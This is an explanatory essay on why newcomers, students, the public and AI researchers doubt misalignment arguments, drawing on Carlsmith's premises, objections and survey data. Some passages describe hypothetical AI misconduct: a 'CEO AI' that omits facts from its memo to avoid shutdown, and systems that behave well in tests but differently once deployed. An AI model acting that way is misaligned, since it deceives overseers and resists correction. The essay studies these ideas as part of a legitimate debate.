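# Why newcomers to computing find misalignment arguments unconvincing

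## The argument newcomers are asked to accept

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. Many cases are minor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an early version of a leading chatbot that sometimes produced unintended threats, including one of blackmail. Some computer scientists and philosophers argue that the same sort of fault in much more capable systems could cause humanity to lose control over its own future. The misalignment argument is the reasoning that leads from "we cannot reliably give capable AI the goals we intend" to "this could be catastrophic".

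Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, take the argument seriously. In May 2023 they and hundreds of other researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people who hear the argument for the first time, including software engineers, remain unconvinced, though they do not all reject the same step.

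### The five premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a version in six premises, which later critics have often taken as their target. A shorter statement needs five:

1. People will build highly capable agents, meaning AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction between steps.
2. The objectives of some of these agents will differ from what people intend.
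3. Many different objectives reward keeping control and resources.
4. People will not notice and correct the fault in time.
5. The result could be catastrophic.

Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in early 2022, presented these steps through an imaginary AI that runs a company. *Interview with cvgig*, the transcript of a conversation with an anonymous computational neuroscientist, contains the script, in which Gates describes a "CEO AI" that can plan many steps ahead and model the people around it. Its owner tells it to maximise profit while trying not to run out of money, exploit people or cause side effects.

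Premise 1 is that somebody builds such a machine. Many versions of the argument assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people or more so across most mental work. Carlsmith assumes a little less. His systems beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans with a model of the world that includes the effects of gaining power over people, and none of this requires consciousness.

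The owner of the CEO AI knows what "exploit" means but could not write it down as a formula. Premise 2 concerns this kind of difficulty. Developers train a system on an objective, often something measurable that stands in for what they want, and the system can meet that objective without doing what they want. This is called goal misspecification. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. A system can also learn the wrong goal from its training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead.

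In the second half of Gates's script, the CEO AI needs human approval for any big plan and must explain the plan in a one-page memo. A memo that short has to leave things out. If certain facts would lead the humans to shut the system down, omitting them makes the profit target easier to reach. Nobody gave the CEO AI an instinct for survival, but staying switched on helps it make a profit, as it would help with almost any other goal. Money and influence help in the same way. Premise 3 rests on this idea, called instrumental convergence, that the same intermediate steps help with many different goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, sums it up as "it’s hard to achieve objectives if you’re dead".

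Premise 4 also depends on the memo, because the owner would learn from it that something was wrong. Carlsmith has no separate premise about detection. He argues instead that misaligned systems may be much easier to build than aligned ones and still look attractive enough to deploy. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which recasts his premises as simpler claims, adds the precondition that some AI systems will have information about whether they are in training or in deployment. A system that can tell the two apart could behave well in every test and differently once deployed.

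For premise 5, Carlsmith contrasts a capable agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. An agent that held on to power would work against the people trying to correct it. Existential risk, the usual term for the worst outcomes, covers human extinction and any similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) confines the term to extinction because most of the debate does.

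The word "could" in the conclusion is easy to miss. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. A reader who gives each of the five premises a probability of 2/3 ends up at (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. Carlsmith's own estimate for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 was roughly 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022. Someone who says "that probably won't happen" may therefore agree with him more than they think. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites other estimates as far apart as 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning.

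### Misalignment and misuse

When Gates asked about the biggest risks of AI, the neuroscientist named government surveillance and military targeting. Both are misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm and the system complies, whereas misalignment can cause harm that nobody wants.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates misuse and misalignment from two other sources of harm. One is mistakes, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The other is structural risk, which arises when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. The paper defines misalignment more narrowly than usual because it requires the system to cause harm "knowingly", although it uses that word broadly enough to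 include biases a model has picked up in training.

The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters when reading polls about fear of AI, because a person can dread what a dictator would do with AI and still think the misalignment argument is nonsense. Remedies for the two dangers can also conflict, since a system that reliably does what it is told is useful to bad people too. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) regard both as catastrophic risks and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

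### Four ways of being unconvinced

The most direct way to resist the argument is to deny one of its premises. Six such objections recur in interviews and published debate.

| Objection | Main target | A version on record |
|---|---|---|
| "It has no desires" | Premise 3 | LeCun, whom Russell quotes: AIs will have no self-preservation instinct unless people build one in |
| "It will understand what we meant" | Premise 2 | The roboticist Rodney Brooks, also in Russell: a program clever enough to subvert society would understand the problems it was causing |
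| "Add a constraint" | Premise 2 | The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig*: give the CEO AI a better objective than profit, such as people's happiness |
| "Turn it off" | Premise 4 | Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote from 2016: humans would notice and switch the computers off |
| "It will be tested" | Premise 4 | Some of the researchers Gates interviewed: people will catch faults before release |
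| "It is far off" | Premise 1 | The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in Russell: it is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars |

Some of these objections don't correspond to exactly one premise. "It has no desires" can also challenge premise 1, if the speaker means that AI will remain a tool and never become an agent. "It is far off" may not challenge any premise, since a person can accept all five and still think the work can wait. For that reason, Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, classifies it as an objection about priorities. He lists "turn it off" among the technical objections.

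One can also accept modest versions of the premises and reject the conclusion, as the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) does in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned but would be harmless, so premise 2 is easy to accept in a weak sense that supports very little. Premise 3 has a similar gap. Even if power would help an agent reach its goals, the agent might not pursue it, because it has other goals too. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught. An agent might also pursue some power without pursuing so much that humanity permanently loses its own. The argument needs the stronger claim that it would pursue that much, and Thorstad holds that the argument's leading defences do not establish this. Both sides expect objectives to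 go wrong somewhat, and they disagree mainly about how badly.

Other people accept much of the argument but set it aside for something they consider more urgent. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the public form of this view as the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation, privacy violations and algorithmic bias. That argument does not contradict any of the five premises. The neuroscientist who spoke to Gates "completely" agreed that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this was dangerous. The neuroscientist also expected unintended consequences to be far worse in general AI than in the systems of 2022, but saw working on such problems as "something to get to eventually", behind other interests and priorities.

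Some people also distrust whoever is making the argument. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and a prominent critic of the extinction debate, sees the warnings as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. Optimists face suspicion too. The neuroscientist discounted Elon Musk's confidence that more money and computing power would produce general AI, because someone investing heavily in the project would naturally say so. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview about the people who build frontier AI, attributes the growing public backlash less to technical concerns than to distrust of concentrated corporate power. A speaker's motive cannot make a premise false, but listeners who can't check premise 3 have to rely on someone's word, so it is reasonable for them to consider that person's motives.

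Earlier catalogues of scepticism are less neutral. Yampolskiy lists more than thirty objections and borrows his vocabulary from the study of climate-change denial, though he allows that "skepticism" is a fair word for doubts about future systems. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) sorts the doubts by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". This scheme assumes that the sceptic is wrong, and it has no suitable category for Thorstad, who knows the literature well, or for someone who disagrees only about priorities.

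### Who the newcomers are

A newcomer here is someone new to the argument, though not necessarily to computers. This includes most of the public, most students and most working engineers. It also includes many machine-learning researchers, because they can build a career on making systems perform well without studying alignment. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and 63% of them had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

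That pattern fits a knowledge-deficit explanation, in which people dismiss the argument mainly because they have not met its concepts. It fits equally well if concern comes first, since people who worry about a subject tend to read about it. Field also recruited most of the survey's safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, so some of the respondents had already chosen the subject.

Direct evidence on people in their first programming course is very thin. Miranda and Yambao (2026), in *Assessing novice programmers' perception of ChatGPT*, asked 413 first-year students to weigh risks against rewards, but the risks were wrong code, misinformation and over-reliance on the tool. The sample excludes students who had used ChatGPT but never for programming, who made up nearly two-thirds of the 1,134 people the researchers approached. The journal received the paper in May 2024, so the students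 were judging a chatbot of that period.

Studies of similar groups mostly find the same practical worries. All five first-year undergraduates in *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought that AI could easily do first-year programming tasks, but that they should still learn to program. The Finnish upper secondary students in *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception* (2025) worried about inaccuracy, bias, cheating and the loss of critical thinking. Engineering students gave similar answers in *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025), although a notable share were also wary of AI's "broader societal and existential implications".

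Researchers have done little to measure even how much beginners trust coding assistants, according to *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025). *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) finds a similar lack of research on how technology students understand AI risk.

Two surveys at Harvard come closer to the subject, though neither singled out beginning programmers. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) asked 273 undergraduates whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused the wording with people at a campus event. The sentence doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so a student who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus can agree with it without having heard of misalignment.

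## What polls of the public show

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want the government to keep AI under human control, and in one poll from September 2026 almost three-quarters said they were concerned that it could threaten human survival. These answers are hard to interpret. A person can agree that AI might cause extinction without thinking it likely, or think it likely but rarely worry about it, and either way may never have heard of misalignment.

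### The polls of 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about 8 in 10 thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. But respondents could call several goals important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. "Human control" is also a broad phrase that could mean a doctor checking a diagnosis or humanity keeping charge of its own future.

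Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm, though those who chose human misuse may still fear the agents.

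Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, dated June 2026. They asked "How risky do you think artificial intelligence will be" for society, for the average American and for the respondent personally, but did not ask about extinction. For society, 48.6% chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale. Nearly 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences. Those consequences could include lost jobs and bad medical advice, so people who agreed did not necessarily expect AI objectives to differ from what people intend.

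One item in the survey comes closer to the misalignment argument. Eom and colleagues asked whether generative AI systems, which produce text and images, "can only do what humans tell them to do". Of the respondents, 41.5% agreed, 33.3% disagreed and the rest did neither. The researchers had already told everyone, in a definition of AI, that some of these technologies can work without human supervision. Many of those who agreed presumably meant that a machine cannot turn against its makers. But the statement could also mean that AI carries out the instructions it is given, which would not by itself make it safe. The imaginary CEO AI in Gates's interviews causes trouble by pursuing the profit its owner told it to pursue.

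Young adults, the group nearest in age to most computing students, are more worried about AI than older adults. Eom and colleagues found that 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 put the risk to society in the top two categories, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 and over. The gap was wider in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. In that survey, 47% of under-30s and 30% of over-65s expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows young adults becoming more concerned about AI in daily life and less excited by it. So if students resist the misalignment argument, general enthusiasm for AI is probably not the reason.

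### How wording moves the answer

Responses to even a simple question about the pace of AI depend on the options offered. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a February survey, 63% said too quickly, 19% about the right pace, 2% too slowly and 16% "not sure". The Associated Press and NORC got almost the same figure for "too fast", but 27% for "about right" and 8% for "too slow", leaving hardly anyone undecided. The polls were taken seven months apart, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, it looks as though some people who seem content with the pace of AI have no firm view and would say so if given the option.

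Questions about extinction produce much larger differences. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a 2023 survey in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. The polling company YouGov asked 20,810 adults about the end of the human race in the same year, and asked a similar question about technology in general in March 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument.

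| Poll | What people were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | 59% agreed, 26% disagreed |
| YouGov, 2023 | The possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
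| YouGov, March 2026 | The possibility that "a technology" will do so | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said likely |

These results do not contradict each other, because the pollsters asked different questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% would probably tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned and Rethink Priorities that the risk should be a global priority, but would tell The Argument that extinction was not likely. Judging by his later estimate, Carlsmith might well give the same answers. Calling extinction likely or unlikely is a rough judgement of probability, whereas concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be, and almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad.

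Milder words for probability, such as "moderate", are hardly more precise. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents to another September poll saw a moderate risk. One respondent might take "moderate" to mean one chance in three, while another might take it to mean one in a hundred.

When YouGov asked about "a technology" in March, 41% were concerned, fewer than the 46% who were concerned about AI in 2023. This is odd because "a technology" includes AI, along with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so concern about it ought to be at least as high as concern about AI alone. Perhaps the word "AI" makes people think of a definite danger in a way that "a technology" doesn't. Opinion may also have changed in the three years between the polls.

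Opinion has moved in both directions in that time. YouGov's figure for AI fell to 36% in a poll of 1,110 adults in late 2024, as MarketingProfs reported, and YouGov recorded a rise after March 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, shows concern rising from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changing among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. If people answered by weighing the premises of the misalignment argument, it would be strange for only one political side to change its mind. The two sides may follow different news, or differ in how far they trust the people now in charge of the technology. Overall, Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

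The pollsters also sampled different groups in different months, and YouGov's 2023 question came third in a series, so the earlier questions could have influenced the answers. To isolate the effect of wording, pollsters would need to give different versions to randomly chosen halves of one sample, as some of the message experiments discussed later do.

### Concern that rarely comes to mind

Salience is how readily a concern comes to mind unprompted, and for AI it was very low in the first half of 2026. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not prioritise AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected it. These figures also imply that most of the voters who prioritised AI did not think extinction was likely.

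AI looks even less salient when people have to name an issue themselves. In mid-June, interviewers for Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked voters to name "the most important political issue right now" in a few words. About a third said the economy. Climate had its own category, with 1%, but AI did not, so any mentions of it must be in the 6% that the pollsters filed under "other" or in a broader category. Both polls came before the September warnings about rogue agents, and AI's salience may have risen since.

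According to Jain, some voters expect extinction but rank it below the price of petrol because the danger stays theoretical until they see it in their own lives. The Wisconsin figures fit this explanation. While 48.6% of respondents rated AI as a high risk to society, only 24.1% rated it as a high risk to themselves. Extinction would kill them too, so anyone who had it in mind should have rated the two risks similarly, unless they expected it after their own death. The gap suggests that most respondents were thinking of harms to other people, such as scams or job losses. Some who tell a pollster that extinction is "likely" may also be expressing gloom about AI rather than a claim they would defend if pressed.

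### Why people disagreed in 2023

Pollsters seldom ask people to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities did so when it followed up its 2023 survey with a new sample, 31.2% of whom disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. The researchers read the explanations of those who disagreed and sorted them into themes, counting some comments under more than one. The third column below multiplies each theme's share by 31.2% to show how common the theme was in the whole sample.

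| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone | A typical comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | 11% | "I think there are much more pressing issues than AI" |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | 7% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| Not yet | 21.6% | 7% | "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages" |
| Control | 8.8% | 3% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
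| Benefits | 8.8% | 3% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
| Not capable | 5.0% | 2% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | 1% | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

By far the most common reason for disagreeing was that other things mattered more, which 43.3% of younger people who disagreed gave, against 27.8% of older ones. A person can hold that view and still accept every premise of the misalignment argument. The objections that occupy most of the published debate were among the least common. Few people wrote that humans would stay in control, fewer wrote that AI was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough to do harm, and only two mentioned its lack of a body.

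The statement's wording may have helped put that reason first. It ranks extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to the comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Rethink Priorities notes that such a person might still support action to reduce the risk. Other respondents brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention, so the wording cannot fully explain the theme. People tend to put other dangers first. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult citizens could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

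Many respondents concluded that nobody needed to worry about AI causing extinction because it could not do so in 2023. Rethink Priorities notes that this conclusion needs further premises, for instance that AI will not become capable soon, or that people could solve the problem quickly once it did. Some respondents may have believed these things without writing them down. One had a better reason for doubt, having written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". The "not yet" objection is the theme most likely to be out of date, since it depends on what AI could do at the time.

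Several of the comments about control contain mistakes. One respondent reasoned that companies "clearly can control exactly what it does" because they had filtered out illegal and sexual content. Another admitted not fully understanding AI and asked why someone couldn't just shut off the computer. These comments look like good evidence for the knowledge-deficit explanation, though Rethink Priorities leaves open whether correcting such mistakes would change anyone's mind or whether the views have deeper causes.

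People who disagree on instinct may come up with a reason only when asked to explain, so the comments show how people defend their answer, which may not be how they arrived at it. A researcher who refuted the objection about switching the computer off might then hear a different one.

### Knowledge about AI and knowledge of the argument

In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking tested more directly whether knowledge and concern go together. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports how 403 people in the United States rated 16 possible problems from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, came 13th, ahead of only low-quality AI content, relationships with AI and the suffering of AI itself. The top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian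 control, which are all mainly forms of misuse. Superintelligence's exact rank is uncertain because the scores in the middle of the list were close, but it scored clearly below the top three. Its average score was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

People who worried a lot about one AI concern, such as plagiarism, tended to worry about others too, including superintelligence. A factor analysis, which looks for hidden variables that could explain correlations between answers, found that one dominant factor accounted for about half of the variance across all 16 concerns. Some of this may come from people who habitually choose high or low numbers on any scale. The rest suggests that a question about extinction partly measures how a person feels about AI in general, which would help explain why so many people express concern about extinction but so few act as though they expect it.

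Participants who said they knew more about AI were neither more nor less concerned on average. Travis M. checked for both straight and curved relationships and found neither. Only one participant claimed no knowledge at all and only ten called themselves experts, so the sample provides little evidence about either extreme, including complete novices, the group that matters most here.

Other polls show a less consistent pattern. In YouGov's late-2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. Experience of the technology industry seems to make little difference. In the March 2026 poll about "a technology", 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned, compared with 41% of the public. People who use AI more are more optimistic, at least about its effects on the country,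 perhaps because enthusiasts use it more. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected a negative impact over ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users.

These results don't settle whether the knowledge-deficit explanation is right, because people can know about AI without knowing the misalignment argument. Someone can use a chatbot every day without having heard of instrumental convergence. Field's survey of experts included a question that named this concept, but the polls of the public had no similar question. In the Annenberg survey, 76% of adults said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but the question did not cover what they had heard. The survey's 13 questions about the effects of AI covered topics from household bills to children's safety online, but not extinction or loss of control.

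Half of Clearer Thinking's participants read something close to the misalignment argument. The researchers randomly assigned 203 people to read a longer description of each concern. The one for superintelligence describes an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible, which takes over the planet's resources and stops anyone from interfering. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in this group than among the 200 who saw only short definitions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But that average covers all 16 concerns, most of which have nothing to do with misalignment, so it provides little evidence about whether the superintelligence description persuaded anyone.

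These polls don't show how many of the unconvinced have considered the misalignment argument and rejected it. Some of Quinnipiac's 25% may have read Carlsmith and rejected a premise, while others may have been rejecting a scenario from a film. The 73% is also hard to interpret, because many of those respondents may have been thinking of misuse rather than misalignment.

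## Surveys of computing students and AI researchers

Surveys do not clearly show that computing students find the misalignment argument more convincing than the public does, or that AI researchers find it more convincing still. We would expect both if people dismissed the argument only because they knew little about computers. Few surveys have covered computing students' views on misalignment. Researchers give a noticeable probability of disaster when asked for one in a survey, but not many bring up the subject on their own.

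### Students

In *Assessing Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy* (2025), Weichert, Kim and colleagues surveyed 117 Virginia Tech students in autumn 2024 and interviewed 13 of them. The researchers recruited through courses on AI, machine learning and computing ethics, and about a third of respondents were graduate students, so few can have been beginners.

Nearly two-thirds of these students used AI for their studies at least a few times a week, 73% agreed that current AI tools bring more benefits than drawbacks, and 79% expected the same of future tools. But nearly 70% also worried about the ethical impact of current AI, and more than 75% worried about that of future AI.

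Weichert and colleagues gave students a list of possible harms and let them choose up to two that worried them. Students most often chose deepfakes or misinformation and data privacy. When asked about the future, fewer chose those two or bias, and more chose job losses, growing inequality and effects on human emotions and behaviour. The researchers suspect that students expect engineers to fix the technical problems while the social ones grow. Students who think that way might regard misalignment as another technical problem that someone will fix. But because each student could choose only two harms, an increase in choices of job losses had to reduce the choices of something else. The wording also changed, from what students "most worry about now" to what would be "most important in the future".

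The topics that the researchers report do not include misalignment. The closest option on the survey's list of harms was autonomous decision-making, which they had added to a set from an earlier survey, but their discussion of the results does not mention it. In the interviews, students brought up jobs, over-reliance on AI, false information, copyright and energy use. The absence of misalignment is only weak evidence of what students would think of the argument, because the interviews lasted about 15 minutes and the question about ethics concerned "the AI technologies you use", which in 2024 mostly meant chatbots and coding assistants.

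Six of the 13 called AI a "tool". One described it as "a tool which you will use to save time", another as "a medium to achieve what you want". They may not have been making the "it has no desires" objection, because the interviewers had already used the word when they asked, "Do you use any AI tools in your day-to-day life?" A student can also call ChatGPT a tool without having any opinion on whether later systems will have goals. Another remark, that "we have not achieved general intelligence yet", sounds more like the "it is far off" objection.

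Two other comments suggest why the subject might not hold a computing student's attention. One student said that ethical problems were hard to see from day to day, "even though I know they're there", because users see only the interface. Another found ethics classes discouraging because the questions never had a definitive answer. Weichert and colleagues think that computing students, who are used to precise answers, may be uncomfortable with questions that have none. Assessing the misalignment argument requires judgements about machines that nobody has built, so it could well cause the same discomfort, though the survey didn't test this.

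Students gave very different answers in other surveys that asked about catastrophe directly. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, 273 of the 326 respondents answered the extinction question, and about 40% of them thought the risk deserved the same urgency as pandemics and nuclear war. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 59% of Americans agreed with nearly the same statement. Disbelief in capable AI can't fully explain the lower figure, because around half of the Harvard students who had taken a class on AI expected it to exceed human abilities on almost all tasks within 30 years. They accepted something close to premise 1, at least on a scale of decades.

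Engineering students expressed far more alarm when a survey asked them to estimate a probability. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* reports that they put the probability of catastrophic consequences from AI at 46.7% on average. The estimates clustered around two peaks, at about 21% and 61%, so few were close to the average. The paper interprets the high estimates as cognitive dissonance, because the same students rated AI's present benefits as neutral or positive. But students can consistently find AI useful now and fear what it will become. "Catastrophic consequences" could also include outcomes much less severe than extinction, such as mass unemployment.

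In April 2024, two researchers from Peking University surveyed 1,028 students of all subjects at Peking and Tsinghua, the two most prestigious universities in China. Their survey was unusual in naming misaligned AI. When they asked for the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Only 17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, while 64% disagreed. They did care about risk, since 85% wanted the government to regulate AI, even though 80% expected it to do more good than harm. And when they ranked the dangers of AI, more of them put existential risk first than any other danger except surveillance. Some people take extinction seriously when they see it on a list of AI dangers. Students at Tsinghua, which has the more scientific intake, were less likely than those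 at Peking University to think that AI would ever surpass human intelligence, so this comparison provides no evidence that technical training makes people more receptive to the argument.

### What worries researchers most, and what they think could happen

The two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to give conflicting results about extinction. About 3% of respondents in one survey named it as their greatest worry, while half of those in the other gave it a probability of 5% or more.

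The 3% comes from a University College London (UCL) study, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 4,260 survey responses from June and July 2024. Of the respondents, 3,718 answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher sorted their answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, below hype about AI at 5.1%. One respondent was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about what people do with much stupider systems.

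The figure for existential risk leaves out much of what this topic covers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0% of answers, and "disempowerment", meaning a loss of human agency or purpose through automation, had another 1.0%. Together the three make up at most 8.4% of answers, which would put them close to misuse. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, similarly warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Ordinary dangers still came up more often, with nearly a quarter of answers mentioning some kind of bad use.

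*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question was how likely it was that advances in AI would one day wipe out humanity or leave it with a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which reuses the question, gives a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who got this version. The mean is much higher than the median because some people gave very large numbers.

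The UCL question measures salience and the AI Impacts question measures probability, so both results can be true of the same person. For example, a researcher who is sure that AI will spread misinformation and thinks there is a 5% chance it will end human civilisation might well name misinformation as their greatest worry. They would then be among the 97% who didn't mention extinction, because the UCL question asks for only one worry. A limitation of the AI Impacts question is that it collects a number even from people who had never thought about the matter and may not do so again.

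It is still odd to give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about fake news. Few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. Perhaps some researchers think the danger is too distant to worry about, or feel that nothing they do will affect it. Others may have given a small-looking number only because the survey asked for an estimate. The voters who expected extinction but ranked it as a less important issue than the price of petrol are similarly puzzling.

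Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still think its risks are high. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues in which 40.9% rated both the benefits and the risks as high, compared with 21.2% of the public.

Researchers' worries varied somewhat with their belief in AGI. The UCL team did not define the term, but 51% of researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Accepting premise 1 therefore seems compatible with either fear or enthusiasm, and most of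 those who accepted it had a main worry other than existential risk or alignment.

### Objections to asking for a probability

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing risk carefully, and wanted researchers to study each danger properly instead.

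His point about assumptions is fair for the questions that contain one, but the extinction question as AI Impacts worded it does not, so a respondent who thought such a machine impossible could have answered zero. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained in the same article that the survey never specified how extinction would happen, so an answer of "5%" could refer to misuse as easily as to misalignment. One of the three versions of the question mentions "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which is closer to the misalignment argument. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, every version had a median of 5% or 10%.

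Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in the article that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Critics had also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has campaigned on the dangers of AI. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct.

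Grace's later defence, in the FAQ, is more detailed and mostly concerns who takes part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Half of the respondents got a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the last page, so the questions did not drive many people away. Dietterich shows that some people refuse because of the content, but Grace thinks they are few. When AI Impacts asked people why they had declined a later edition, only 12 replied, and two of them said they feared the consequences of such research.

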